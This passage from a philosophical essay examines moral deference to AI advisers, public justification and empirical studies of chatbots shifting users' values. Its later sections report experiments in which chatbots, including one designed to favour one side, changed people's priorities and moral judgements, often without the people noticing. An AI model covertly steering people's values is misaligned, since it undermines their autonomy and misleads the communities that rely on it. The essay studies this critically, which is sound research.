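Hills's explanation for why Eleanor seems odd is that she gains knowledge without moral understanding. Hills also considers whether there is no moral knowledge to pass on, or whether reliable moral advisers are too hard to identify. But these doubts apply just as much to Eleanor's own moral judgements, and the people who find her odd think she should make up her own mind. Moral understanding requires six abilities, which the retired teacher would need to understand why the police should have a warrant.

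| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She follows a neighbour's account of why the police need a warrant |
| Explain in her own words | She explains it to her sister without borrowing the neighbour's phrases |
| Get from the reason to the conclusion | She learns that the cameras check people under no suspicion, and concludes that the police need a warrant |
| Do the same in a similar case | She learns what number-plate cameras record, and works out what rule they need |
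| Get from the conclusion to the reason | She hears that the police need a warrant, and can say why |
| Do the same in a similar case | She hears that number-plate cameras need one too, and can say why |

Hills thinks people acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so the adviser can't provide them by announcing the answer. She also requires the conclusion to be true. The four abilities this account has used to judge the town's residents don't require a true conclusion, but they include stating an opponent's reasons fairly, which Hills leaves out. The teacher could have all six of Hills's abilities and still not know why the shopkeeper disagrees with her.

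Hills gives two main reasons why moral understanding matters. It helps people judge new cases correctly, and it lets them do the right thing for the right reasons, which philosophers call acting with moral worth. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

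A reliable adviser weakens the first reason, because the teacher can ask it about number-plate cameras when the police want them, though she would still have to notice that they raise a moral question. It doesn't affect the second reason, which McGrath (2026) also relies on in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, the abstract of a talk she gave in August. She argues that someone who purely defers can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and that this explanation also works well for deference to artificial moral advisers.

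Not everyone accepts that moral worth requires understanding. Hills reports an argument by Julia Markovits that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, so someone who takes moral advice might too. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that the credit for an action taken on moral advice likewise belongs to the adviser.

### Three replies in defence of deference

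The simplest reply is that deference doesn't reduce understanding. If Eleanor doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong, she has no understanding of why it is wrong, so she can't lose any by believing her friend. If she already understands, her friend's agreement may help her keep her view when she meets a clever counterargument. Either way she can go on thinking, and it is probably easier to work out why something is wrong once you know that it is. So the value of understanding gives her a reason to keep thinking after her friend tells her the answer, but no reason to refuse to listen. This seems right about deference in itself, although whether people do keep thinking once they have the answer is a question for experiments.

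A second reply is that testimony can sometimes convey understanding. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential testimony, where the speaker has done nearly all the thinking, from cooperative testimony, where the listener's earlier thinking plays a significant part. In one example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent animals and can say why. He orders cuttlefish, and his sister tells him that he shouldn't because they are really smart. He connects this to reasons he already grasps, and so understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish.

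The example challenges Hills less than it seems to. Sascha's sister gives him a reason, so her testimony isn't pure, and he lacked a fact about cuttlefish, which Hills allows people to take on trust. Boyd's other main example is more relevant to the dispute. A girl knows why it is wrong to hit her sister but hasn't considered her brother's pain, and her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. According to Boyd, the girl would lose her new understanding if she stopped trusting her mother. But if she had really grasped that her brother feels pain too, she could surely keep that understanding without trusting her mother.

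Boyd leaves open whether wholly deferential testimony is a problem, but the distinction is still useful for designing an adviser. The bus driver already knows why unequal mistakes are unfair. If an adviser reminded her that the cameras may also keep more people from ethnic minorities out of the square, she could apply the same reasons to this new burden. Her neighbour, who first heard of the cameras this morning, has no such reasons to apply, so the adviser would first have to explain why unequal mistakes are unfair.

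Sliwa defends deference by appealing to humility. For example, a student suspects that her friends are bullying a new girl but knows she is likely to make excuses for them, so she asks someone outside the group. Some people may also be better at certain moral distinctions because they have had more practice, as radiologists are better at reading X-rays. Taking advice seems sensible in such cases, and Sliwa sees no real difference between taking moral advice and trusting moral testimony. She thinks examples such as Eleanor's look bad for other reasons. In a worse example, a man on a lake shore phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, and it disturbs us that he needs to ask.

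The shopkeeper has reason to doubt his own judgement. If he has been robbed twice, he may underrate the harm of mistaken stops, and the driver has probably thought about that harm much more. Hills accepts much of this. She thinks people with poor judgement should sometimes do what a better judge tells them, and that deference is usually not ideal but sometimes acceptable. So she and Sliwa disagree less about what Eleanor should do than about whether anything would be missing once Eleanor had done it.

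Imagining a perfect adviser helps to separate the competing explanations of why moral deference looks suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that it looks suspicious because people are deferring to someone no better placed than themselves. If so, the suspicion should disappear once everyone knows that the adviser is better placed. On McGrath's view, it should remain. She also reports Williamson's suggestion that the suspicion reflects a local cultural preference for autonomy. In that case, it might remain even if nothing is wrong with deferring.

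### What changes when a group defers

The argument from moral worth becomes weaker when a council defers. People stopped by the police have good reason to prefer a just rule that councillors adopted on trust to an unjust one that councillors understood thoroughly. Each councillor may earn less credit for her vote, but protecting residents matters more.

Handling new cases becomes more important. Police officers and judges have to apply a warrant rule to situations the council never discussed, such as a lost child in a crowd, so somebody has to know what the rule is for. The adviser could answer each query, but only if an officer recognised that the situation was difficult and asked.

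A group also has a way of catching its adviser's mistakes, provided its members think for themselves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat an AI system's output as one reason to weigh with their other evidence, not as a replacement for their judgement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The adviser is right with probability *a*, and each resident, judging independently, is right with probability *r*. If *k* residents all disagree with the adviser, the odds that it is right are

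$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{k}$$

If the adviser is right 95% of the time and each resident 70%, one dissenting resident lowers the chance that the adviser is right to about 89%. She should still follow its advice, with a little less confidence. If five residents independently reach the opposite answer, the chance falls to about 22%, and the town should take their answer instead.

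Real residents share many of the same mistakes, partly because they read the same newspapers, so five of their judgements provide less evidence than the formula implies. But if they all adopt the adviser's view after hearing it, their agreement doesn't check that view at all. A town that uses an adviser should therefore collect residents' judgements before sharing the adviser's view with them. This argument from accuracy gets weaker as the adviser becomes more accurate, and it wouldn't apply to a perfect adviser.

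### The argument from public justification

Eleanor's decision binds only Eleanor, whereas the council's decision allows the police to check the teacher whether she agrees or not. Many political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, have thought that this kind of power requires a justification to the people subject to it. Applied to the adviser, the argument has five steps:

1. A law allows officials to use force against people, including people who think the law is wrong.
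2. Adults are free and equal, so none of them may force another without a justification.
3. The justification must be one that the people under the law could reasonably accept, even if some of them don't.
4. "The adviser recommends it" isn't such a justification, because it gives a resident nothing to assess or answer.
5. So a council that can offer only the adviser's verdict wrongs the residents it forces to comply, even if the verdict is right.

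Few people would reject the first two premises. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject the third and say that the teacher has no grounds to complain about a correct rule. Defenders of the third premise reply that residents will keep disagreeing about which rule is correct, so each of them needs some protection from others who are certain they are right.

If the adviser is reliable, the fourth premise is the hardest to defend. People who don't understand safety tests still accept that a car is safe because engineers have tested it, and the shopkeeper could say that they can trust the adviser's record in the same way. This reply works well for facts such as error rates, but less well for value priorities, because the teacher can ask which losses the adviser counted and how much weight it gave them. If everybody knew that the adviser was always right, its verdict would give her a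 strong reason to believe that the rule was justified, though she still wouldn't know what justified it. But in any actual town, reasonable people will doubt the adviser, which makes the premise much easier to defend.

None of the argument's five steps requires anyone to understand the reasons for a decision. If the adviser published excellent reasons that nobody read, premise 4 would no longer apply to it. The argument therefore counts only against an adviser that gives no reasons. To count against one that does, it needs the further premise that somebody must be able to tell whether the published reasons are good. Revel and Pénigaud's warning that a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything supports this premise.

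### Who has to understand

Every citizen should be able to get the reasons for a decision in a form she could follow if she took the trouble. This is more reasonable than requiring every citizen to understand those reasons. Hardly any law would be legitimate by that stricter standard, since most people have heard little about police use of facial recognition and probably know even less about food additives.

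Another answer is that the people who deliberate should understand the reasons on everyone's behalf, as the 50 members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council did. The other residents would still be deferring to someone, but the driver can ask a member why the group wanted independent tests, and if the members are varied enough, she may find one who shares her concerns. This doesn't work if the members also relied on the adviser.

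Officeholders have the strongest duty to understand the reasons for a decision, because they use the town's power and residents can remove them. If a mother asks her councillor why the police stopped her son and the councillor can only say that the software recommended the rule, nobody is answering for the rule. A councillor should have something close to Hills's six abilities for every rule she votes for, and should also be able to say what its opponents have lost.

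The town also needs some people outside government to understand the councillors' reasons, including people on the losing side, who have the strongest motive to look for faults. If only councillors understood the reasons, nobody outside the council could tell whether they were any good.

### Losing a vote and hearing from the other side

Researchers can test whether understanding the reasons for a decision helps the losers accept it. Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people who don't get the result they wanted still accept it as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of encouraging this consent with 181 American workers recruited through Prolific.

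An AI system interviewed participants for 45 minutes about their lives, their jobs and three policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and hiring at home before looking abroad. A visual display showed each person interviewed as a small figure, placed further to the right the more a language model expected them to support the policy, and higher the more relevant their experiences were. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear clips of each person's voice. On average they opened four and listened for about six minutes.

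Participants were split into four groups of 42 to 48 people, which had both the interview and the display, only the interview, only the display, or neither. Everyone voted on the three policies and then saw a page announcing the results. Fulay and colleagues had arranged for every result to go against the participant's vote, and they chose which profiles to display so that the average support in those profiles agreed with the announced result.

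The table shows the display's effects in standard deviations. The first column is for people who had not done the interview, and the second is for people who had. Each value in the second column is the first column's value plus the paper's estimate of how the interview changed that effect.

| Outcome | Without interview | With interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Willingness to abide by decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 |
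| Feeling that one understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Feeling that one had learned about the topics | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Feeling that one had learned about other people | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.06 |

Fulay and colleagues emphasise the effects in the first column. The display also made the participants in that column see others as more rational and worthy of respect. Among people who had been interviewed, it had much less effect on trust and on how much they felt they had learned about the topics. The researchers suggest that those people had invested more in the process and resented losing more. The interview itself made people feel more heard, but the evidence for this is weaker because the interviewed participants had returned after a week, while the others were new recruits.

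Support for the policies didn't measurably change in either column, which is evidence that people can feel they understand more without agreeing more. One participant said that knowing someone's background "helped me understand why they feel that way, but I still disagree". Another, who had seen the display and still lost, complained that the only explanation on offer was that a majority had wanted the policy, and said, "That's not a reason." A defender of public justification might make the same objection.

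The comparison favours the display because people who didn't see it got almost no information about anyone else. A page of written reasons might have done as well. The study also shows that people can feel they understand a decision when they don't. On a scale that probably ran from 1 to 7, viewers rated their understanding of why each decision was made about 1.2 points higher than non-viewers did, and their trust in the legitimacy of the votes about 1.5 points higher. But no vote had decided anything. The researchers needed this deception to study people who had lost a vote. The voices were real, so viewers may well have learned something true about other workers, but what they thought they had learned about the decisions was false. A council could use the same display to win trust for a result it had fixed.

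One question, which came closer to testing an ability, asked whether participants felt confident predicting why different people would support or oppose a proposal. The display's effect on their answers was smaller and not statistically significant. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived learning. Their software already asked viewers to guess how the person in each profile would vote, but the figure's position on the scale gave the answer away. If the software had hidden that position, the researchers could have compared the guesses with what the person had said.

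### Accepting the verdict of an ideal process

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans that came closer to asking about a perfect adviser. The survey tested whether people who disagree about moral questions might agree on how to settle them. Respondents, who came from an online panel that was not nationally representative, rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy, including democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts and thinking about the issue for a very long time.

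The researchers then described a future society in which everyone is smarter than the smartest people today, is better educated than today's professors, considers all perspectives and wants the best solution. Average agreement with the seven methods rose, but it fell when respondents had to imagine that the method contradicted their own moral view, and fell further when the contradiction was about abortion. Even then, respondents on average still agreed with every method except asking friends and family.

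These answers don't necessarily show that people would defer to a verdict without knowing the reasons for it. Respondents heard no reasons for the imagined verdict, but they judged only whether such a process makes good policy. They didn't say that they would obey it or change their minds, and their other answers suggest that many wouldn't. Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious wouldn't change their view, and over 80% of all respondents thought their moral beliefs were unlikely to change over the next ten years.

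The scenario also explains much of the approval, because anyone told to imagine wise, informed and benevolent people will find it hard to say that such people would make bad policy. Most respondents expected the methods to produce results a bit closer to their own views, and those who expected this more tended to approve more, although the correlations were below 0.5. The researchers also mention that people tend to agree with survey statements in general. The results were weaker when Hobbhahn and colleagues worded questions adversarially, for instance by putting people with opposite moral or political beliefs in charge, which is closer to the experience of losing.

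The researchers' first survey didn't mention AI. In 2023, they asked another 1,000 Americans which values should go into AI assistants, government advisers and robots that are smarter than humans. *Aligned with who*, a forum post about the results, quotes their conclusion that respondents may be open to AI systems that follow a process for improving values.

Hypothetical answers like these can show that people don't regard their own moral views as final on policy, but not that the teacher would accept an adviser's ruling. She would first have to believe that this adviser, built by some company and bought by her council, was the ideal process she had in mind. A more informative study would give people an actual ruling against them from a real system and show the reasons to a random half of them. Researchers could then test whether the reasons made people more willing to comply, and whether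 those who complied could explain the ruling to somebody else.

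## Whether talking with AI changes people's values

Hobbhahn and colleagues found in a survey that most people expect their moral beliefs to last. In experiments published in 2026, researchers found some changes after a single session with AI.

Suppose the bus driver discusses the cameras with a chatbot. She might change her verdict and support a trial instead of a ban. Or she might still want the ban but give more weight than before to catching robbers. In either case, she might not notice the change and believe she had always thought this way. Researchers can measure changes in verdicts and weights by asking similar questions before and after a conversation. To find out whether people noticed a change, they also have to ask them about it.

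### Measuring priorities with the Schwartz questionnaire

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's priorities without recommending anything. Participants answered the same Schwartz questionnaire used in the VAPT study, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resemble the person each item describes.

Schwartz places the 19 values around a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones to conflict, so people who put getting ahead first usually give less weight to the welfare of others. Most of the values fall into four groups, two on the personal side and two on the social side.

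| Group | What it covers | Side | Items in each short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change (*OC*) | Independence, excitement, pleasure | Personal | 4 |
| Self-enhancement (*SE*) | Achievement, power, wealth | Personal | 3 |
| Conservation (*CO*) | Security, tradition, conformity | Social | 5 |
| Self-transcendence (*ST*) | Care for others, equality, tolerance, nature | Social | 5 |

The researchers needed to measure the same people three times without repeating an item, so they split the 57 items into three forms of 19. (Each form also has an item on humility and one on saving face, which fall between groups and don't count here.) They then worked out how far each person favoured the personal side:

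$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

Each letter pair stands for a person's average rating in that group. Suppose the retired teacher averages 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 4.8 for self-transcendence. Her score is about 4.07 − 4.5 = −0.43, which puts her on the social side. If she later raises only her self-enhancement rating, by one point, her score rises to zero, which means she gives both sides equal weight. If she instead rates every item a point higher, her score stays the same, because the formula measures her priorities and not how high her ratings are overall.

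### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 American adults for a single session that typically took about half an hour. Participants read three real requests for advice from Reddit, each of which set someone's own interests against other people's. In one, a person has to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes where they live now. After reading each request, participants wrote their advice and filled in one form of the questionnaire.

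No one used AI for the first or third request. For the second, 150 people first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, with 50 assigned to each. The researchers instructed the models to help participants reason and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output. It restated the considerations already in the request, and readers couldn't reply to it.

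Compared with the readers, the people who talked with a model moved towards the personal side, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of the movement came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Their raw ratings for self-transcendence hardly fell, so they didn't report caring much less about other people. Past experiments in which researchers tried to change people's priorities produced small-to-medium effects, so these effects are large for a conversation that named no values.

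Because the control group also read AI text, these figures measure what conversation adds to reading. They don't measure the whole effect of using AI, since reading might also have changed people's priorities and no group answered the second request without AI. Talking also took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and people who had spent that time discussing the request with a friend might have changed their priorities in the same way.

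Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings contributed, because earlier audits found that commercial models express values typical of rich Western countries. Shared leanings would explain why three companies' products pushed people in nearly the same direction, but the experiment doesn't establish that they were a cause. To test this, researchers could measure how much space each model gave to personal and social considerations, or give a human partner the same instructions and see whether people move the same way.

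By the third request, the groups no longer differed measurably. The researchers call the shift temporary, which is right about the effect of the conversation, but people did not return all the way to where they had started. About a third of the narrowing in the gap between the groups came from the readers also drifting towards the personal side. Perhaps the requests, or answering the questionnaire repeatedly, moved everyone a little.

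So the experiment provides good evidence that participants' priorities shifted, but no evidence that their verdicts changed, because the researchers didn't score which option participants recommended. Participants also rated the AI on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and these ratings did not predict whose priorities shifted. A council therefore couldn't identify the residents whose priorities had shifted by asking who had liked the chatbot. We also don't know whether participants noticed the shift, because nobody asked them whether their priorities had changed, and those who gave the AI the same rating may have differed in how much they noticed.

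An experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, gives more direct evidence about whether people notice AI's influence on their views. People wrote about social issues with an assistant designed to favour one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side. Most were unaware of the influence, and warnings didn't reduce the effect.

### Chatbots with a moral outlook

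A chatbot deliberately given a moral outlook can change people's values for longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One reasoned from rules, such as never harming an innocent person, while the other judged actions by their results for everyone.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

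In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two outlooks disagree about it. In the other half, the act would do too little good, and both outlooks reject it. Comparing the two halves separates concern for results from concern for rules. If $R_1$ is the share of acts a person rejects in the first half and $R_2$ the share in the second, the usual formulas are

$$U = R_2 - R_1 \qquad\qquad D = \frac{R_1}{1-U}$$

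*U* measures how inclined a person is to judge by results, and *D* measures how inclined she is to judge by rules. Someone who rejects 6 of the 10 beneficial acts and 9 of the 10 others scores *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.86. If she later rejects only 4 of the beneficial acts, *U* rises to 0.5 while *D* falls only to 0.8. A count of her answers would show that she had become more willing to accept harm, but not that the change came mostly from a greater inclination to judge by results.

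After the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on *D* than the other group (*d* = 0.90), and people who had talked with the results-based one scored higher on *U* (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk but were still substantial (*d* = 0.53 and 0.73, respectively).

The experiment had no group without AI, but participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the differences between groups still show that the chatbots' outlooks mattered. Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of these differences as a sign that people had internalised the principles. However, participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so they could have repeated conclusions they remembered without having changed their values.

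The second experiment partly answers this objection. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with the control group, users of the rule-based chatbot scored higher on *D* (*d* = 0.77) and users of the results-based chatbot scored higher on *U* (*d* = 0.67). Participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination, firearm restrictions and government surveillance. They were asked to imagine that their local government was considering each policy.

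Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising *D*, made people less willing to vote for all 11 policies. The policies, which included both abortion freedom and the death penalty, had no common political direction, but each would be new. The researchers suggest that people who are anxious not to break a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are. If that is right, a resident who had used this chatbot might oppose both introducing cameras in a town without them and removing them from a town that already had them.

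These estimates are indirect: each is the chatbot's effect on *D* multiplied by the link between *D* and people's views of a policy, and that link may have other causes. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether any effect on policy views lasted for weeks.

The results-based chatbot also changed people's inclinations, but it had no consistent effect on their policy views. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who all care about results can still disagree about what a policy's results will be. The shopkeeper and the driver could both give more weight to consequences and then disagree more about the policy, if he thinks of arrests and she thinks of mistaken stops.

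### Whether the reasons did the persuading

Neither of these studies shows whether people changed their views because they understood an argument. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined this in three UK experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online.

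In the first experiment, 189 people read advice to act either generously or selfishly, and their answers leaned towards the advice they had read. The experiment had no comparison group without advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the people were told that it came from a philosopher with a PhD and the other half that it came from ChatGPT. The label had no detectable effect on their answers, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

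In the second, 490 people judged a dilemma before and after using a chatbot called AdviceAI. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice on other problems first. For example, it advised one person with lazy teammates to put at least three kinds of potted plant in the workspace. Participants rated this version much less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma shifted their judgments about as much as the good version's advice did.

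The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. Some participants saw sensible reasons, such as what they could do with the extra $100. Others saw only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the facts. The rest saw absurd reasons, for example that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

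On a 100-point scale, people who saw no reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. People who saw sensible reasons didn't move significantly further, and people who saw absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none. They also mention an independent study by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice likewise made it no more persuasive.

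This is evidence that people defer, but the reasons may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect, since the published averages imply that people who saw sensible reasons moved about 10 points. Readers of the laptop dilemma can also see without AdviceAI's help that $300 is better than $200. Restating the two prices may have reminded people of the only serious argument for selling online. Sensible reasons would probably make more difference in the town, where the driver's neighbour may never have thought about unequal mistakes.

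Landes and colleagues asked participants in a follow-up question whether they would have given the same answer regardless of what AdviceAI recommended. Responses did not differ detectably between the groups, even though the absurd reasons had moved people in the opposite direction from the other two versions. Participants therefore seem to have been poor judges of AdviceAI's effect on them.

Age and confidence may also affect how easily people change their minds. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants considered two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, they could divert it with a switch, killing one person instead. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge in front of it. An experimenter then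 reminded them of their answers and played a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud before answering again.

About 32% of participants reversed their judgement about the switch, and 37% about the footbridge.

| Age group | Reversed on the switch | Reversed on the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 28 | 23% | 32% |
| 65 to 83 | 39% | 41% |

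The age groups' reversal rates were not quite significantly different statistically, although older people's ratings did move significantly further on the switch dilemma. Age is also hard to separate from familiarity, since 84% of the younger participants had used a language model before and only 12% of the older ones had. Older participants who reversed on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the tests of cognitive ability. Trust in AI didn't predict who reversed on either dilemma. People were more likely to reverse a judgement if they found it difficult or, on the switch dilemma, if they had little confidence in their answer.

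No participants heard the same arguments from a person, so the results don't show that AI was especially persuasive. The study also had no group that answered twice without hearing a rebuttal. Some participants may have changed their minds on a second reading anyway, or because they felt that the experimenter who played the rebuttal expected them to. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister the study or test whether the reversals lasted.

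### Telling learning from distortion

Changing one's mind after a conversation is often good. If a bias test clears the software and the driver now supports a trial, she has applied her own value to a new fact. If she supports it because a chatbot kept bringing up robberies and she stopped thinking about the mistaken stops, the conversation has distorted her judgement. She votes the same way in both cases, so the difference has to lie in how she reached her decision.

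Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser from judging the adviser's reasons for oneself. This is a good place to start, but a person can also judge reasons carefully after hearing only half of them. A change is more likely to be learning if it meets these conditions:

1. Good reasons move the person further than poor reasons or none.
2. She can explain what changed her mind and apply it to a new case without the AI.
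3. A model designed to favour the other side would not have moved her just as far the other way.
4. She still stands by the change after finding out how the model worked and what its designers had told it to do.

Duration isn't on the list, because people forget what they have learned and can hold on to a distortion for years. The effects Lyu and colleagues measured after two weeks are more worrying than the brief shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment only if those effects were distortions.

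They probably were, at least in part, because they do badly on the third condition. People were randomly assigned a chatbot and moved towards its outlook. Someone who had never thought about why rules matter may still have learned something from the rule-based chatbot. But she heard only one side of an old dispute, and she would have needed to hear the other chatbot too before she could weigh the two sides.

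In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, people partly met the first condition. They rejected absurd reasons, so they weren't deferring blindly, but good reasons didn't sway them detectably more than no reasons did. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, unsure participants changed their minds more often, which is reasonable if they were open to argument because they were unsure. Older people who reversed their judgment on the footbridge dilemma had lower test scores, which is less reassuring because it suggests that some gave in to an argument they found hard to answer.

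The researchers did not ask people in any of these experiments to explain a change of mind and then apply it to a new case. They also did not explain how the chatbot worked and then measure people's views again. Both steps would be easy to add.

*DeliberationBench* instead compares AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, a process many people already accept as fair. It uses the results of four such polls on 65 policy proposals. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed some of those proposals, and the rest, as a control, discussed travel. On average, the opinions of those who discussed the proposals shifted in ways that resembled the changes in the polls. There was no such resemblance in the control group.

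This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the models weren't pushing people toward views they wouldn't have reached through informed discussion. But two processes can produce similar averages in different ways, as the authors acknowledge. Unlike the AI conversations, the polls also brought opinions closer together. The standard also applies to groups, not individuals. Even if the town's average moved exactly as it would have in a deliberative poll, the driver might have moved for a bad reason and the shopkeeper for a good one.

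### Neutral prompts with different results

The reflector that Li and colleagues tested did not change the average direction of people's policy opinions, whereas Rahman and colleagues' thinking partner, which was also supposed to be neutral, changed people's priorities. Both results can be true because the researchers measured different things. A resident can give more weight to her own interests without changing her opinion of the cameras. Opinions can also change in opposite directions, leaving the average the same. For example, a shift towards personal concerns might make the shopkeeper more supportive of the cameras, because he wants to protect his shop, and the teacher more opposed, because she wants to cross the square unchecked.

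The two prompts were also neutral in different ways. The reflector's replies were short and consisted mainly of questions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, every conversation opened with a request for the main considerations. The models' first replies were typically 87 to 191 words long, so the models had to select which considerations to mention and how much to say about each. Those choices can influence people even if a model recommends nothing.

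Timing and subject matter may also have contributed. Rahman and colleagues measured priorities within minutes of the conversation, using requests chosen to set personal concerns against social ones. Li and colleagues compared overall opinion change after a group discussion, when a brief shift might have faded, and their policies didn't set those concerns against each other as clearly. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the reflector's users both the policy question and the Schwartz questionnaire before and after the discussion.

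### What a shared shift could do to a vote

Small individual changes matter more to a group if they all go the same way, because they don't cancel out.

Suppose the town's 1,000 residents are evenly divided on limited use of the cameras, and that the strength of their views follows a bell curve. If a conversation shifts everyone's priorities by *d* standard deviations, and the correlation between those priorities and their views of the cameras is *r*, the share in favour becomes roughly

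$$\Phi(r \times d)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. This assumes that the priorities actually drive the views. With a shift of 0.4, which is about what Rahman and colleagues found, and a modest correlation of 0.3, the share rises from 50% to about 55%. A tie becomes a majority of nearly 100 votes, although hardly any resident would feel that much had happened. For cameras, the correlation with personal focus could well be close to zero, since personal concerns can count on either side. It would probably be higher for a question such as whether to raise local taxes to pay for social care.

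Using models from several companies may guard against this influence when their biases differ, but in this experiment ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction. Checking whether residents had started to sound alike might also miss the shift, because people can all move in the same direction and still differ from each other as much as before. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers detected no convergence in the advice they wrote or in the direction of their priorities.

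A chatbot that always argues against the user isn't neutral for a group either, because it can move the group towards a tie even while treating everyone the same. Suppose 650 residents want the cameras and 350 don't, and a chatbot gives each of them the best case for the other side. If a third of each camp changes its mind, roughly as in Tamura and colleagues' experiment, the split becomes 550 to 450.

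The council could better guard against brief shifts by holding the vote some days after residents have talked with the chatbot. It could also record their priorities before the conversation and show them any difference afterward. Neither would undo a change that lasts for weeks, but seeing the difference would at least give residents a chance to consider why their priorities had changed.

The town could also look for a shared shift by having a random half of its residents vote before they use the chatbot and the other half afterwards. But with 500 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six percentage points, so a five-point shift could decide a close vote without anyone being able to detect it. Many towns would have to pool their results to find such a shift, or the companies that run the chatbots would have to test for it before the towns use them.

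## Whether reliance on AI weakens people's judgement

Critics call the gradual loss of judgement through reliance on AI deskilling. A resident could lose the skill of weighing safety against privacy even if all the advice she took was right. A town may never detect a chatbot's effect on a single close vote, and deskilling would be even harder to detect because it could take years and would leave residents less able to notice it. This concern is separate from whether people should take moral answers on trust and whether one conversation temporarily shifts their priorities.

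### From lost practice to unchecked advice

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss the risk of deskilling from artificial moral advisers, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Applied to a town's decisions, the argument runs as follows:

1. People become good at judging moral and civic questions, and stay good at it, through practice.
2. An adviser that supplies answers takes away occasions for practice.
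3. So people who rely on it get worse at judging without it.
4. They need the same judgement to check the adviser's answers.
5. So the more they rely on the adviser, the less able they are to tell when it is wrong.

The claim about practice is plausible, but most of the support for it concerns other skills. Vallor argues that people can't use a formula to identify which features of a situation matter morally, so they have to learn to notice them through repetition. Landes and colleagues cite evidence that people who constantly use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way, but they don't offer measurements of moral judgement. People also get moral practice all the time. Whatever software the council buys, the retired teacher will still have to decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Civic judgement seems more at risk, because most people seldom have to weigh police powers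 against privacy, so an AI adviser could take away most of the practice they would get.

Whether an adviser takes away practice depends on what its users would have done without it. The teacher would have thought about the cameras herself, but the bus driver's neighbour might have ignored them. If so, he loses no practice by asking a chatbot, although he may not learn anything either. Landes and colleagues warn that people who lose access to an adviser will go back to their previous moral state. They would have failed to improve, which is less alarming than a decline, but it could be serious for a teenager who has always had an adviser and never learned to do without one.

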